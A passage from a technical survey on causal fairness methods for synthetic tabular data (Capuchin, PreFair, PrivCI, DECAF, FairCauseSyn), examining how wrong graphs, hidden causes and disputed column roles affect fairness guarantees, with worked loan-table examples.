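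Women have a higher approval rate at both levels of education because education is a collider on the path S→A←U→Y. Women are less likely than men to get a degree, so a woman who has one is more likely than a man who has one to have wealthy parents. Among people without a degree, women are also more likely than men to have wealthy parents. In Salimi and colleagues' example of a college where qualifications decide admission, department plays the same role as education.

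The table therefore satisfies justifiable fairness but not conditional independence. Capuchin, PreFair and PrivCI enforce conditional independence, so they give everyone with a degree an approval rate of 0.71 and everyone else 0.29. This removes a difference of 0.025 that favoured women. It also makes a degree appear to add 0.42 to the chance of approval, although its true effect is 0.3, because the gap between the two rates now includes the influence of parental wealth. Since more men than women have degrees, the parity gap grows from 0.06 to 0.084. Women's overall approval rate falls from 0.47 to 0.458.

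A causal generator that uses the graph S→A→Y gives the same result without cutting any arrows, because its approval network takes only education as input. If the publisher notices that approval still depends on sex and adds a direct arrow S→Y, the generator can reproduce the recorded rates. The arrow would suggest that the lender discriminates against men, and cutting it would widen the parity gap to 0.085. It is impossible to tell from the three recorded columns whether the lender favours women or reacts to parental wealth.

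#### When the model leaves out sex

A hidden cause can also make a model unfair even when the recorded decisions are fair. Suppose unrecorded household income is unrelated to sex and affects both postcode and approval, but postcode itself has no effect on approval. A person lives in a well-off area with probability 0.2 + 0.2S + 0.4U, where U now stands for high income. Education depends only on sex, and the approval formula is unchanged.

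The recorded decisions have no conditional gap, and no directed path runs from sex through postcode to approval. A publisher who knew this graph and looked only for directed paths would release the table unchanged. But if a lender trains a model on education and postcode, leaving out sex to avoid discrimination, the model will use postcode to estimate income. Men are more likely to live in well-off areas than women with the same income, so the model overestimates men's incomes. Its scores for men and women with equal education differ by 0.024 on average.

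A model that also uses sex can correct for this and has no such gap on average. Capuchin's rule and greedy PreFair prevent the problem in either case by removing the link between postcode and approval.

#### DECAF's test with a hidden cause

Van Breugel and colleagues assume causal sufficiency but argue that their generator can still work with hidden causes if the order of generation gives a valid factorisation of the recorded columns. They add that counterfactual definitions of fairness would require correcting for the hidden cause, which is not possible in general.

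To test this, they deleted education level from the credit data and the graph, then repeated the credit experiment at different strengths of added discrimination. Their plots show that DECAF's unawareness and demographic-parity cuts reduced unfairness about as much as FairGAN did, with more realistic data and better predictions.

This test measures the parity gap and the effect of switching ethnicity. It does not measure the gap among people with equal admissible attributes, which is the only one of the three measures that reveals the problem in the parental-wealth example. The test therefore does not address the disagreement between the two criteria.

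### Influences that cancel

Faithfulness fails when the effects along two routes cancel, as in the earlier variant of the loan table, where the approval probability is 0.5 + 0.3A − 0.3X and the parity gap is zero. The guarantees of Capuchin, greedy PreFair and DECAF do not depend on faithfulness, but it matters when a publisher uses the data to decide whether a repair is necessary or which arrows to draw in the graph.

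In an example by Salimi and colleagues, one department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and another does the reverse, but the college as a whole admits 32% of each. A publisher who looked only at the overall rates would find no disparity to repair.

If the routes nearly cancel, the small remaining difference would be hard to detect, because chance typically moves the measured parity gap by about 0.03 in a sample of 500 men and 500 women.

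Cancellation can also mislead an algorithm that infers arrows from independencies. In the altered loan table, sex and approval are independent but become dependent when education is held fixed, which is the typical pattern of a collider. The algorithm would therefore tend to draw S→A←Y, as if approval caused education. The independence of education and postcode given sex would instead suggest A→Y←X, which reverses the arrow between education and approval.

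Repairing such a table can create a parity gap. If the publisher cuts X→Y, women lose the advantage that postcode gave them, while men keep their advantage from education. DECAF's random surrogate gives scores of 0.65 with a degree and 0.35 without one, which raises the parity gap from zero to 0.06. Greedy PreFair raises it to 0.058. Both methods remove the conditional gap, as the publisher asked, but a publisher who cares mainly about equal approval rates would be better off not repairing the table.

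### Disagreements over column roles

Every method in this group that enforces conditional or justifiable fairness depends on the publisher's choice of admissible attributes, and no statistical test can show that the choice is right. The usual measure of success can't reveal a wrong choice, because it is calculated using the same admissible attributes. A publisher who wrongly treats postcode as admissible, along with education, will measure no conditional gap in the original loan table and conclude that the table needs no repair.

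Researchers disagree most visibly about COMPAS, where the outcome is reoffending:

| Source | Protected | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Pujol and colleagues | Sex, race | Number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony |
| Ghahramanpour and Milani | Race | Age |
| Golob and colleagues, broad roles | Race | Prior offences, charge, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours |
| Golob and colleagues, narrow roles | Sex, race, age group | Charge |

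PreFair and PrivCI have no admissible column in common, because Ghahramanpour and Milani explicitly bar both of the columns that Pujol and colleagues accept in PreFair. Golob and colleagues make age a protected attribute in their narrow roles.

There are reasons on both sides of the disagreement over prior offences. They record something about a person's past conduct and help predict reoffending. But if police search one racial group more often, its members will have longer records for the same conduct. A generator that treats the record as admissible will keep any racial difference that arises this way, and its conditional gap will not show it. Treating only age as admissible removes this difference, but a fair model then cannot distinguish a first offender from someone of the same age with ten offences.

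On Adult, the choices are closer:

| Source | Protected | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Salimi and colleagues | Gender | Education, occupation, working hours, age and others |
| Pujol and colleagues | Sex, race, native country | Education, occupation, working hours, type of employer, capital gains and losses |
| Van Breugel and colleagues | Gender | Education, occupation, working hours, type of employer |
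| Ghahramanpour and Milani | Gender | Education, occupation, working hours |
| Golob and colleagues, broad roles | Sex | Education, occupation, working hours, type of employer |
| Golob and colleagues, narrow roles | Sex, race | Education, working hours |

All six treat education and working hours as admissible. Salimi and colleagues also treat age as admissible, but Ghahramanpour and Milani do not. Only Pujol and colleagues list capital gains, which are a form of income. Golob and colleagues also use Pujol and colleagues' roles on both datasets, as their third assignment.

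A choice can be wrong even when all six sets of roles agree on it. Women may work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care, so a critic could reasonably reject working hours as a neutral ground for predicting income. All six sets would preserve that part of the disparity.

The guarantee also depends on the list of protected attributes. In their Adult experiment, van Breugel and colleagues removed the arrows from sex, marital status and relationship to income, but left the influence of race. They call race "highly problematic" and say that their method could remove its influence too. A table that is fair with respect to gender can therefore still contain racial discrimination.

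If a publisher mistakenly lists race as inadmissible instead of protected, greedy PreFair still prevents a direct link between race and the outcome, but PrivCI and exhaustive PreFair do not.

Wrongly accepting a column reduces fairness. If the publisher accepts postcode in the loan table, greedy PreFair leaves the same gap as PrivCI, 0.057, among real people with equal education. Wrongly rejecting a column reduces accuracy. If the publisher rejects education as well as postcode, PreFair has no fair tree to choose and DECAF makes approval random.

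### Whether sex and race are separable causes

A more basic objection concerns the node S itself. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal graphs misrepresent what sex and race are. They think social facts make up these categories, much as beliefs, practices and doctrines make up a person's religious status rather than being effects of it as a separate trait.

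A causal graph instead needs what they call "Sex-On-Its-Own", a trait inside a person that produces social effects outside it. The graph also requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one causal mechanism without changing the others. In their college example, the effect of sex on career objectives must be separable from its effect on the choice of department, and both must be separable from a decision maker's preference for men. Sex must also keep its social meaning when these relations change.

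In the loan table, the objection puts the arrow S→A in doubt. If unequal access to education is part of what it means to be a woman in the lender's society, then education is not simply an effect of sex, and it is unclear what do(S = 1) changes. The same applies to race and postcode where segregation has shaped both the neighbourhoods and the racial categories.

One reply is that a study of discrimination does not have to change race itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that many experiments change only a signal of race, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names. A researcher can easily change the name separately, regardless of what race is.

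This reply works for a direct arrow from sex to approval, because the lender might react to the box marked "sex" on the form. It does not help with the loan table, which has no such arrow. Changing the box would not change any applicant's education or postcode, and the whole difference of 0.12 comes through those two columns.

A related proposal treats perceived race as the cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reject this too in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, arguing that perceiving someone's race often cannot be separated from perceiving other features relevant to the decision.

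*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) offers a reply that keeps race as a cause by treating it as a high-level description of more detailed features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. The analyst states which features make up race, and intervening on race then means changing those features. This makes the intervention precise and preserves a causal account of discrimination, which matters because US employment law prohibits certain actions taken "because of" sex.

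This reply shifts the dispute to which features are admissible. If the publisher decides that postcode partly makes up race, then a lender who reacts to postcode is reacting to race itself, and the publisher can hardly declare postcode admissible. If postcode is only an effect of race, the publisher can still declare it admissible. The publisher cannot tell from the records which description is right.

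The objection most weakens definitions that require an intervention on S, such as justifiable fairness and path-specific fairness. Conditional independence requires no such intervention, so even if the objection is right, Greedy PreFair still ensures that an optimal model gives people with equal education equal scores. But a publisher who calls this fair assumes that a degree represents the same thing for men and women, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument gives a reason to doubt that.

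### Effects by method

The table below shows how each error affects the loan example or the variants described above. "Path-based cuts" covers Zhang and colleagues' method, CFGAN's penalty on forbidden paths, and the directed-path cuts that Golob and colleagues use in causal generators. CFGAN's figures also assume that its penalty works perfectly. Gaps for missing and reversed arrows refer to real applicants.

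| Error or failed assumption | Capuchin's independence rule, greedy PreFair | Exhaustive PreFair, PrivCI | DECAF's d-separation cuts | Path-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow S→X | No effect | No effect on the method, but a conditional gap of 0.057 remains anyway | Conditional gap of 0.06 remains | Conditional gap of 0.06 remains |
| Extra arrow S→X | No effect, but the method gives up postcode anyway | No effect | Needless loss of accuracy | No change if the method only penalises measured effects; otherwise a needless loss of accuracy |
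| Reversed arrow X→S | No effect | No effect | No effect | Conditional gap of 0.06 remains |
| Hidden common cause of education and approval | Conditional gap closes, but parity gap grows from 0.06 to 0.084 | Same | Same, if the graph is S→A→Y | Same, if the graph is S→A→Y |
| Education and postcode routes cancel | Conditional gap closes, but greedy PreFair's parity gap grows from 0 to 0.058 | Conditional gap of 0.053 remains among real applicants | Conditional gap closes, but parity gap grows from 0 to 0.06 | Same as DECAF if the method cuts X→Y |
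| Postcode wrongly admissible | Postcode's influence remains | Postcode's influence remains | Postcode's influence remains | Postcode's influence remains |
| Sex is not a separable cause | Independence holds, but its causal interpretation is in doubt | Same, for the release | Independence holds, but the graph's causal interpretation is in doubt | The definition of a forbidden effect is itself in doubt |

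## Discovered and partly known graphs

Publishers who have no causal graph can use an algorithm to estimate one from the data. Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, observe that researchers working on causal fairness either take the graph as given or estimate it with a single algorithm, PC, without examining how a different graph would have changed their conclusions about fairness. They list the method of Zhang, Wu and Wu, the source of DECAF's graph for the Adult dataset, among those that rely on PC.

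### How algorithms estimate a graph

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a constraint-based algorithm, which means that it works from tests of independence:

1. Link every pair of columns.
2. Remove the link between two columns if a test finds them independent, either outright or given some of their neighbours. Store the set of columns that separated them.
3. If two unlinked columns share a neighbour that is not in their stored set, direct both links into that neighbour, which makes it a collider.
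4. Direct any other link whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

With unlimited data from the loan table, PC removes the link between sex and approval, which are independent given education and postcode, and the link between education and postcode, which are independent given sex. PC did not need to condition on approval to separate education from postcode, so it draws A→Y←X. The links S–A and S–X stay undirected because three fully directed graphs imply the same independencies: sex causes both education and postcode, education causes sex, which causes postcode, or postcode causes sex, which causes education. PC rules out only the graph in which education and postcode both cause sex, since it would contain a second collider. The three remaining graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independencies.

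Score-based algorithms look for the graph with the best balance of fit and simplicity. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = ln L − (k/2) × ln N,

where L is the probability of the data under the fitted graph, k is the number of probabilities to estimate and N is the number of records. Adding the arrow S→Y to the loan table's graph would require four more probabilities. That costs 13.8 points and improves nothing, so the arrow stays out. The best-known algorithm of this kind, greedy equivalence search (GES), adds links one at a time while the score rises and then removes links on the same principle. Equivalent graphs have equal scores, so GES also returns a class.

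More data does not solve this. In a shorter version of their study, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 records from a known graph with seven arrows. PC and GES directed four arrows and left three undirected, because reversing those three and adjusting the parameters can produce exactly the same distribution.

Stronger assumptions can determine the directions of links. The LiNGAM algorithm assumes that every effect is linear and that the random disturbances do not follow a normal distribution. It recovered the whole graph when the simulated noise was uniform, but made several mistakes when the noise was normal. It also needs continuous columns, which excludes most tables about people. Fast causal inference (FCI) instead weakens PC's assumptions by allowing hidden common causes. It therefore leaves more undecided, and marks the ends of links whose direction it cannot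 establish.

#### PC on a thousand records

PC can get even the equivalence class wrong in a table of realistic size. Among the 1,000 loan applicants, 52% of people in well-off areas have a degree, compared with 48% elsewhere. If education and postcode were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. At the usual significance threshold of 0.01, PC would therefore treat them as independent and store an empty separating set. Sex is their shared neighbour and is not in that set, so step 3 would direct both links into sex, wrongly making education and postcode causes of sex.

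The expected difference would be statistically significant only with about 4,100 records. On the same 1,000 records, BIC ranks the true graph above the one with both arrows into sex, which needs one more probability and fits slightly worse. Two standard algorithms can therefore disagree about a four-column table with no hidden causes or privacy noise.

### How the graph changes the verdict

The three graphs in the loan table's equivalence class fit the data equally well, but they divide the difference of 0.12 differently:

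| Arrows at sex | Total effect of sex on approval | Through education | Through postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A and S→X | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A→S→X | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| X→S→A | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

A publisher who cuts forbidden directed paths would cut X→Y in the first two cases and nothing in the third. DECAF's rule for conditional fairness cuts X→Y in all three, because equivalent graphs have the same d-separations.

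Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues measured how far such differences go on real data. They ran PC, FCI and GES on several standard datasets, and where an algorithm left links undirected, they tried every permitted direction and recorded the range of effects. The only background knowledge they supplied was a rough order in time. These are some of the results, where a positive number means a disadvantage for the protected group:

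| Dataset | Effect | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Total effect of race | 0.050 (FCI) | 0.125 (PC, GES) |
| COMPAS | Effect of race through age and sex | −0.064 (PC) | 0.096 (PC) |
| Adult | Total effect of sex, GES graph only | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| Adult | Effect of sex through age and marital status | −0.003 (PC, FCI) | 0.184 (PC, FCI) |
| German credit | Total effect of sex | 0 (GES) | 0.074 (PC) |

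On COMPAS, reversing one link in PC's graph changed the result from indirect discrimination against black defendants to discrimination in their favour. PC and FCI also drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not. A publisher who wanted only fairness through unawareness would therefore have to remove that arrow if they used PC or FCI, but would have nothing to remove if they used GES.

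Part of this range comes from graphs in which age causes race, which nobody should accept. The algorithms could include that link because the time order put race, sex and age in the same group, and the lowest total effect on COMPAS depends on it. If a background rule forbids any cause of race, the PC and GES graphs largely agree. The total effect is 0.125 in both, and the estimates of the effect through age and sex are 0.096 and 0.084. The rule does not explain why race and age are linked at all, since race does not plausibly cause age either. A likelier reason is that the data cover only people who were arrested, and neither PC nor GES allows for such selection.

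*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on the Adult dataset with race, sex, age and marital status as the attributes of interest. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. GES found a directed path to income from sex but not from race. FCI found a fully directed path to income from marital status but none from race, sex or age.

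The two studies also conflict on whether there is a direct arrow from sex to income. PC and GES both omitted it in the 2022 study and included it in the 2026 study. The studies used different columns, and the earlier one imposed a time order. The unawareness cut removes this arrow, so a publisher's choice of columns could determine whether the cut has any effect.

Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a "Causal Card" to any causal claim about fairness. The card records the graphs considered, the assumptions, the known omissions and whether the finding holds across the alternative graphs. They want to keep "no path from race was found under this specification" distinct from "race has no effect". Such a card would be especially useful for a synthetic table, because the table's users cannot rerun causal discovery on the real records.

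### Asking a language model

Column names such as "sex" and "income" carry information that a language model can use but independence tests don't. The method in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) queries a language model about one pair of columns at a time. It chooses the next pair by a score that combines the strength of the association in the data, the model's confidence in earlier answers and a penalty for repeated questions. If the model answers yes, the method adds an arrow unless that would create a cycle.

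The test required a known graph, so one was invented over the 15 columns of the Adult dataset, with 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. Data were generated from this graph four times with different random seeds. Each time, noise was added to the numeric values, 5% of the categories were replaced with wrong ones, and a hidden cause affected schooling, capital gains and working hours. Precision is the share of the proposed arrows that are right, and recall is the share of the true arrows found.

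| Method | Arrows proposed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 |
| NOTEARS (continuous optimisation) | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 |

Only their method found both direct arrows without adding a false one from age. PC and GES missed both arrows. Asking about every pair of variables found both but also added the false arrow from age.

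For a publisher, though, missing arrows do more damage than extra ones, so the most accurate graph in this table is not the safest. Zanna and Sano's method found about 13 of the 28 arrows. Asking about every pair found about 23 but also added 46 false ones.

The method may perform worse on a new dataset. Zanna and Sano based their graph on published work about fairness, which is probably in a language model's training data. On a medical network with 221 specialised variables, their method's recall fell to 0.075. They also report the best settings from each tuning run, but a publisher who does not know the true graph could not choose settings that way. Every dataset in the comparison contained both the noise and the hidden cause, so the results do not show how much damage each did.

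### Fairness on partially directed graphs

Instead of completing the graph, one can use only the relations that hold in every graph of the equivalence class. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the columns by whether they descend from the protected attribute. Definite descendants do so in every graph of the class, possible descendants in some but not all, and definite non-descendants in none. A predictor that uses only non-descendants is counterfactually fair, so the sorting determines which columns it may use.

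Listing every graph in the class would be slow, but Zuo and colleagues prove a criterion that avoids it. The criterion uses the neighbours of S through which a direct path could lead to a column T. T is a definite descendant of S if S has a definite arrow into one of these neighbours, or if two of them are not linked to each other.

The loan table shows why the second condition works. Without background knowledge, education and postcode are only possible descendants of sex, because either could be its cause. Approval is still a definite descendant. Education and postcode are not linked, so if both pointed to sex they would form a collider, which the data rule out. Sex must therefore point to at least one of them, and both lead to approval.

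Their most useful result here concerns protected attributes that nothing causes. Every link at such an attribute points away from it, so each other column is either definitely a descendant or definitely not. The predictor can then be as fair as if the whole graph were known, no matter how many other links are undirected. In the loan table this leaves no usable column, so everyone gets a score of 0.5. A larger table might still have usable columns, such as age or region of birth.

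Counterfactual fairness also blocks the route through education, so Zuo, Li and colleagues use a criterion with admissible attributes in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024). Switching S must make no difference to the prediction once the admissible attributes are fixed by intervention. They call this interventional fairness, a name that Salimi and colleagues use for something else. It is weaker than justifiable fairness because it does not check larger sets of columns.

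A predictor meets the criterion exactly if it uses only admissible attributes and definite non-descendants of S. To keep more accuracy, Zuo and colleagues let it use every column and minimise

average loss + λ × | P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1), do(A = a)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0), do(A = a)) |.

The number λ sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. To compute the effect, Zuo and colleagues add the prediction to the graph with an arrow from every recorded column. These arrows are certain because the program calculates the prediction from those columns, and they prove that adding the arrows leaves a valid partially directed graph. The effect still has to be the same in every graph in the class. For the original approval rates in the loan table, the effect is 0.06 if sex causes postcode and zero if postcode causes sex, so the penalty has no single value until someone rules out one direction. If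 sex causes postcode, a predictor that gave postcode a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would have a penalty of 0.02 before multiplication by λ.

Both methods assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias. They don't need every link to be directed, but they still rely on the algorithm to find the right links.

### Graphs over groups of columns

Finding the links is hardest in wide tables. Forty columns form 780 pairs, and PC may test each pair many times. If a publisher sorts the columns into eight groups, such as schooling, housing and employment, there are only 28 pairs of groups. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) trains fair predictors from a graph of such groups, without needing to know the arrows inside each group. An arrow from one group to another means that some column in the first causes some column in the second.

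The grouped graph is still only partly directed, so the causes of the protected attribute differ between the graphs in the class. Estimating the attribute's effect on a prediction requires adjusting for those causes. Chikahara's method therefore lists the sets of groups that could be the causes, enlarges a set where necessary to block every non-causal path, estimates the unfairness under each set, and penalises the largest estimate. One of the sets is right for the true graph, so if the largest estimate is small, the true effect is small too.

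In the loan table, sex could have no cause, or its only cause could be education or postcode. With no admissible attributes, a model that reproduces the original approval rates has an effect of 0.12 if sex has no cause and 0.06 in the other two cases. The method would train against the largest value, 0.12, which is the true effect here. If postcode really caused sex, however, the predictor would lose accuracy to remove an effect twice as large as the real one.

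Chikahara reports a better balance of fairness and accuracy than existing methods on simulated and real data. The guarantee holds only if there are no hidden common causes, a form of faithfulness holds, and the grouping creates no cycles. Grouping can easily create a cycle. If education affects occupation and occupation affects salary, putting education and salary in one group creates arrows in both directions between that group and occupation. For someone releasing data, a group must also not mix column roles, because if education and postcode were in the same group, there would be no way to cut the route through one and keep the route through the other.

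### The standard fairness model and FairCauseSyn

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts variables into four groups fixed in advance: the protected attribute; the outcome; the confounders, which are associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it; and the mediators, which the protected attribute affects. The disparity then splits into a direct effect of the protected attribute on the outcome, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect from the confounders.

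An analyst only needs to place each column in a group, which is enough to detect a direct effect but not to separate permitted routes from forbidden ones. Education and postcode are both mediators in the loan table, so the model gives a single indirect effect of 0.12 for the two together. The placement can also be wrong. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) assigns columns to these groups from discovered graphs, so an algorithm's mistakes carry over into the three effects.

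Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FAIRCAUSESYN*, use the standard fairness model to steer a data generator. They show a language model selected examples from a table of real patients, ask it for new rows, and check each batch for realism and for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. If a batch fails, they revise the prompt and try again. Their dataset has 299 patients with heart failure. Sex is the protected attribute, age is the confounder, and clinical measurements and smoking mediate the effect of sex on death.

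| Data or model | Total disparity | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | −0.012 | −0.048 | −0.047 | 0.012 |
| Synthetic data | −0.049 | −0.043 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary model, real data | 0.013 | 0.006 | −0.016 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary model, synthetic data | −0.043 | −0.029 | −0.022 | 0.036 |
| Fair model, real data | 0.025 | −0.007 | −0.054 | 0.022 |
| Fair model, synthetic data | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.008 | −0.010 |

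The synthetic data deviate from the real data by less than 10 percentage points on these measures, which Nagesh and colleagues report as less than 10%, but the relative changes are much larger. The indirect effect disappeared, and the total disparity became four times as large. The total equals the direct effect minus the other two, so the direct and indirect effects almost cancel in the real data, and the total grows when the indirect effect is lost. The estimates of the total vary by more than 0.05 in either direction, so its increase may be due to chance, but the loss of the indirect effect is well outside its margin of 0.007.

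The paper also reports that synthetic data reduce bias by 70%. This figure refers to the direct effect in models trained with a separate fairness method called FairAdapt, which shrank from −0.007 to −0.002. Publishers worry about users who train ordinary models, and in this test an ordinary model had a larger direct effect when trained on the synthetic data than on the real data.

Unlike DECAF and PreFair, FairCauseSyn has nothing in its generator that prevents a forbidden influence. Its only safeguard is a check on finished batches, which is subject to sampling error. Its prompts contain examples from real patients, and it has no mechanism for differential privacy.

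### Satisfying several graphs at once

Experts may disagree about more than the directions of edges, and their graphs then belong to different equivalence classes. In 2017, Russell and co-authors proposed training a single predictor to be approximately fair under every candidate causal model. Their method penalizes unfairness under each model, so nobody has to decide which model is right.

The idea is simple to apply to a generator with removable arrows. Suppose one expert believes that sex affects where people live and another denies it. DECAF's rule would cut X→Y under the first graph and nothing under the second. Making every cut that either graph requires gives a release that passes the test under both. A new candidate graph can only add cuts, so a publisher who includes far-fetched graphs may end up with a random outcome column. The publisher should also train the generator on a graph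 that contains all the disputed arrows, if that creates no cycle, since extra arrows do little harm to training.

None of this helps if every candidate shares the same mistake, such as leaving out a hidden common cause.

### Bounds when a cause is hidden

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Kilbertus and co-authors (2019) applied it to counterfactual fairness by searching for the largest violation that hidden causes of limited strength could produce. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024) developed bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects. Zanna and colleagues cite the Schröder paper and *The Fragility of Fairness*, by Fawkes and co-authors (2024), as evidence that conclusions about causal fairness can depend on assumptions about hidden causes.

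The earlier example with unrecorded parental wealth is small enough to work through. Among degree holders, the recorded approval rate was 0.70 for men and 0.725 for women, which looks like a preference for women. To know whether it is one, we need the approval rates if everyone had a degree. For each group this is

p × r + (1 − p) × q,

where p is the share with a degree, r is their recorded approval rate, and q is the rate that the people without a degree would have had with one. Nobody has recorded q. For men, p is 0.6, so the result is 0.42 + 0.4q. For women, p is 0.4, so it is 0.29 + 0.6q.

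Let δ be the largest difference between q and r that the analyst considers possible in either group. It measures how much hidden advantages could separate people with and without degrees.

| Assumption | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause (δ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.725 | −0.025 |
| δ = 0.02 | 0.692 to 0.708 | 0.713 to 0.737 | −0.045 to −0.005 |
| δ = 0.125 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.80 | −0.15 to 0.10 |
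| None | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.29 to 0.89 | −0.47 to 0.53 |

The difference lies between −0.025 − δ and −0.025 + δ, so the apparent preference for women is established only if δ is below 0.025. In the example, the true value of δ is 0.125 for both sexes, and the interval in the third row includes the true difference of zero. The interval in the last row requires no assumption about q, but it is too wide to be useful.

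Knowing the direction of the hidden influence narrows the range. If parental wealth can only help, people without a degree would not have done better than those who have one, and for δ = 0.125 the range shrinks to between −0.075 and 0.05, which still includes zero. The analyst cannot get δ from the table and has to argue for a value from other evidence, such as a survey that records parental income.

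The bound applies to the lender's original decisions. The publisher can use it to judge how confident to be that enforcing independence removes discrimination rather than the effect of parental wealth. The bound isn't needed for the scores of a model trained on greedy PreFair's release, because those scores depend only on education.

### From a fair predictor to a fair table

Apart from FairCauseSyn, the methods above for partly known graphs, several candidate graphs and hidden causes produce fair predictors rather than synthetic data. A publisher does not control which predictor users train, but can train a fair one and use it to generate the outcomes. The publisher generates the other columns by any method, then draws each synthetic outcome at random with the probability that the fair predictor gives. The best model that a user can then train on all the columns is the fair predictor itself.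 For example, if it gives a probability of 0.65 to people with a degree and 0.35 to the rest, the resulting loan table matches DECAF's release.

As with greedy PreFair, the guarantee holds only for users who keep the columns that the synthetic outcome depends on. A penalty also leaves some unfairness in the predictor, which carries over to the table.

Privacy is harder to preserve with these methods, because none of them limits what its output reveals about the records it reads. PC runs its independence tests on the real records, and 15 columns require 105 tests in the first round. Each test would need noise and a share of the privacy budget. Language models that answer from column names alone use none of the budget, although Zanna and Sano's method also uses associations in the data.

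Running causal discovery on a private synthetic table would use no more of the privacy budget, but it would recover the generator's structure instead of the real world's. PC would find no link between postcode and approval in greedy PreFair's loan table. A penalty computed on PrivCI's table would likewise miss the forbidden route through postcode, because that table lacks the link between sex and postcode.
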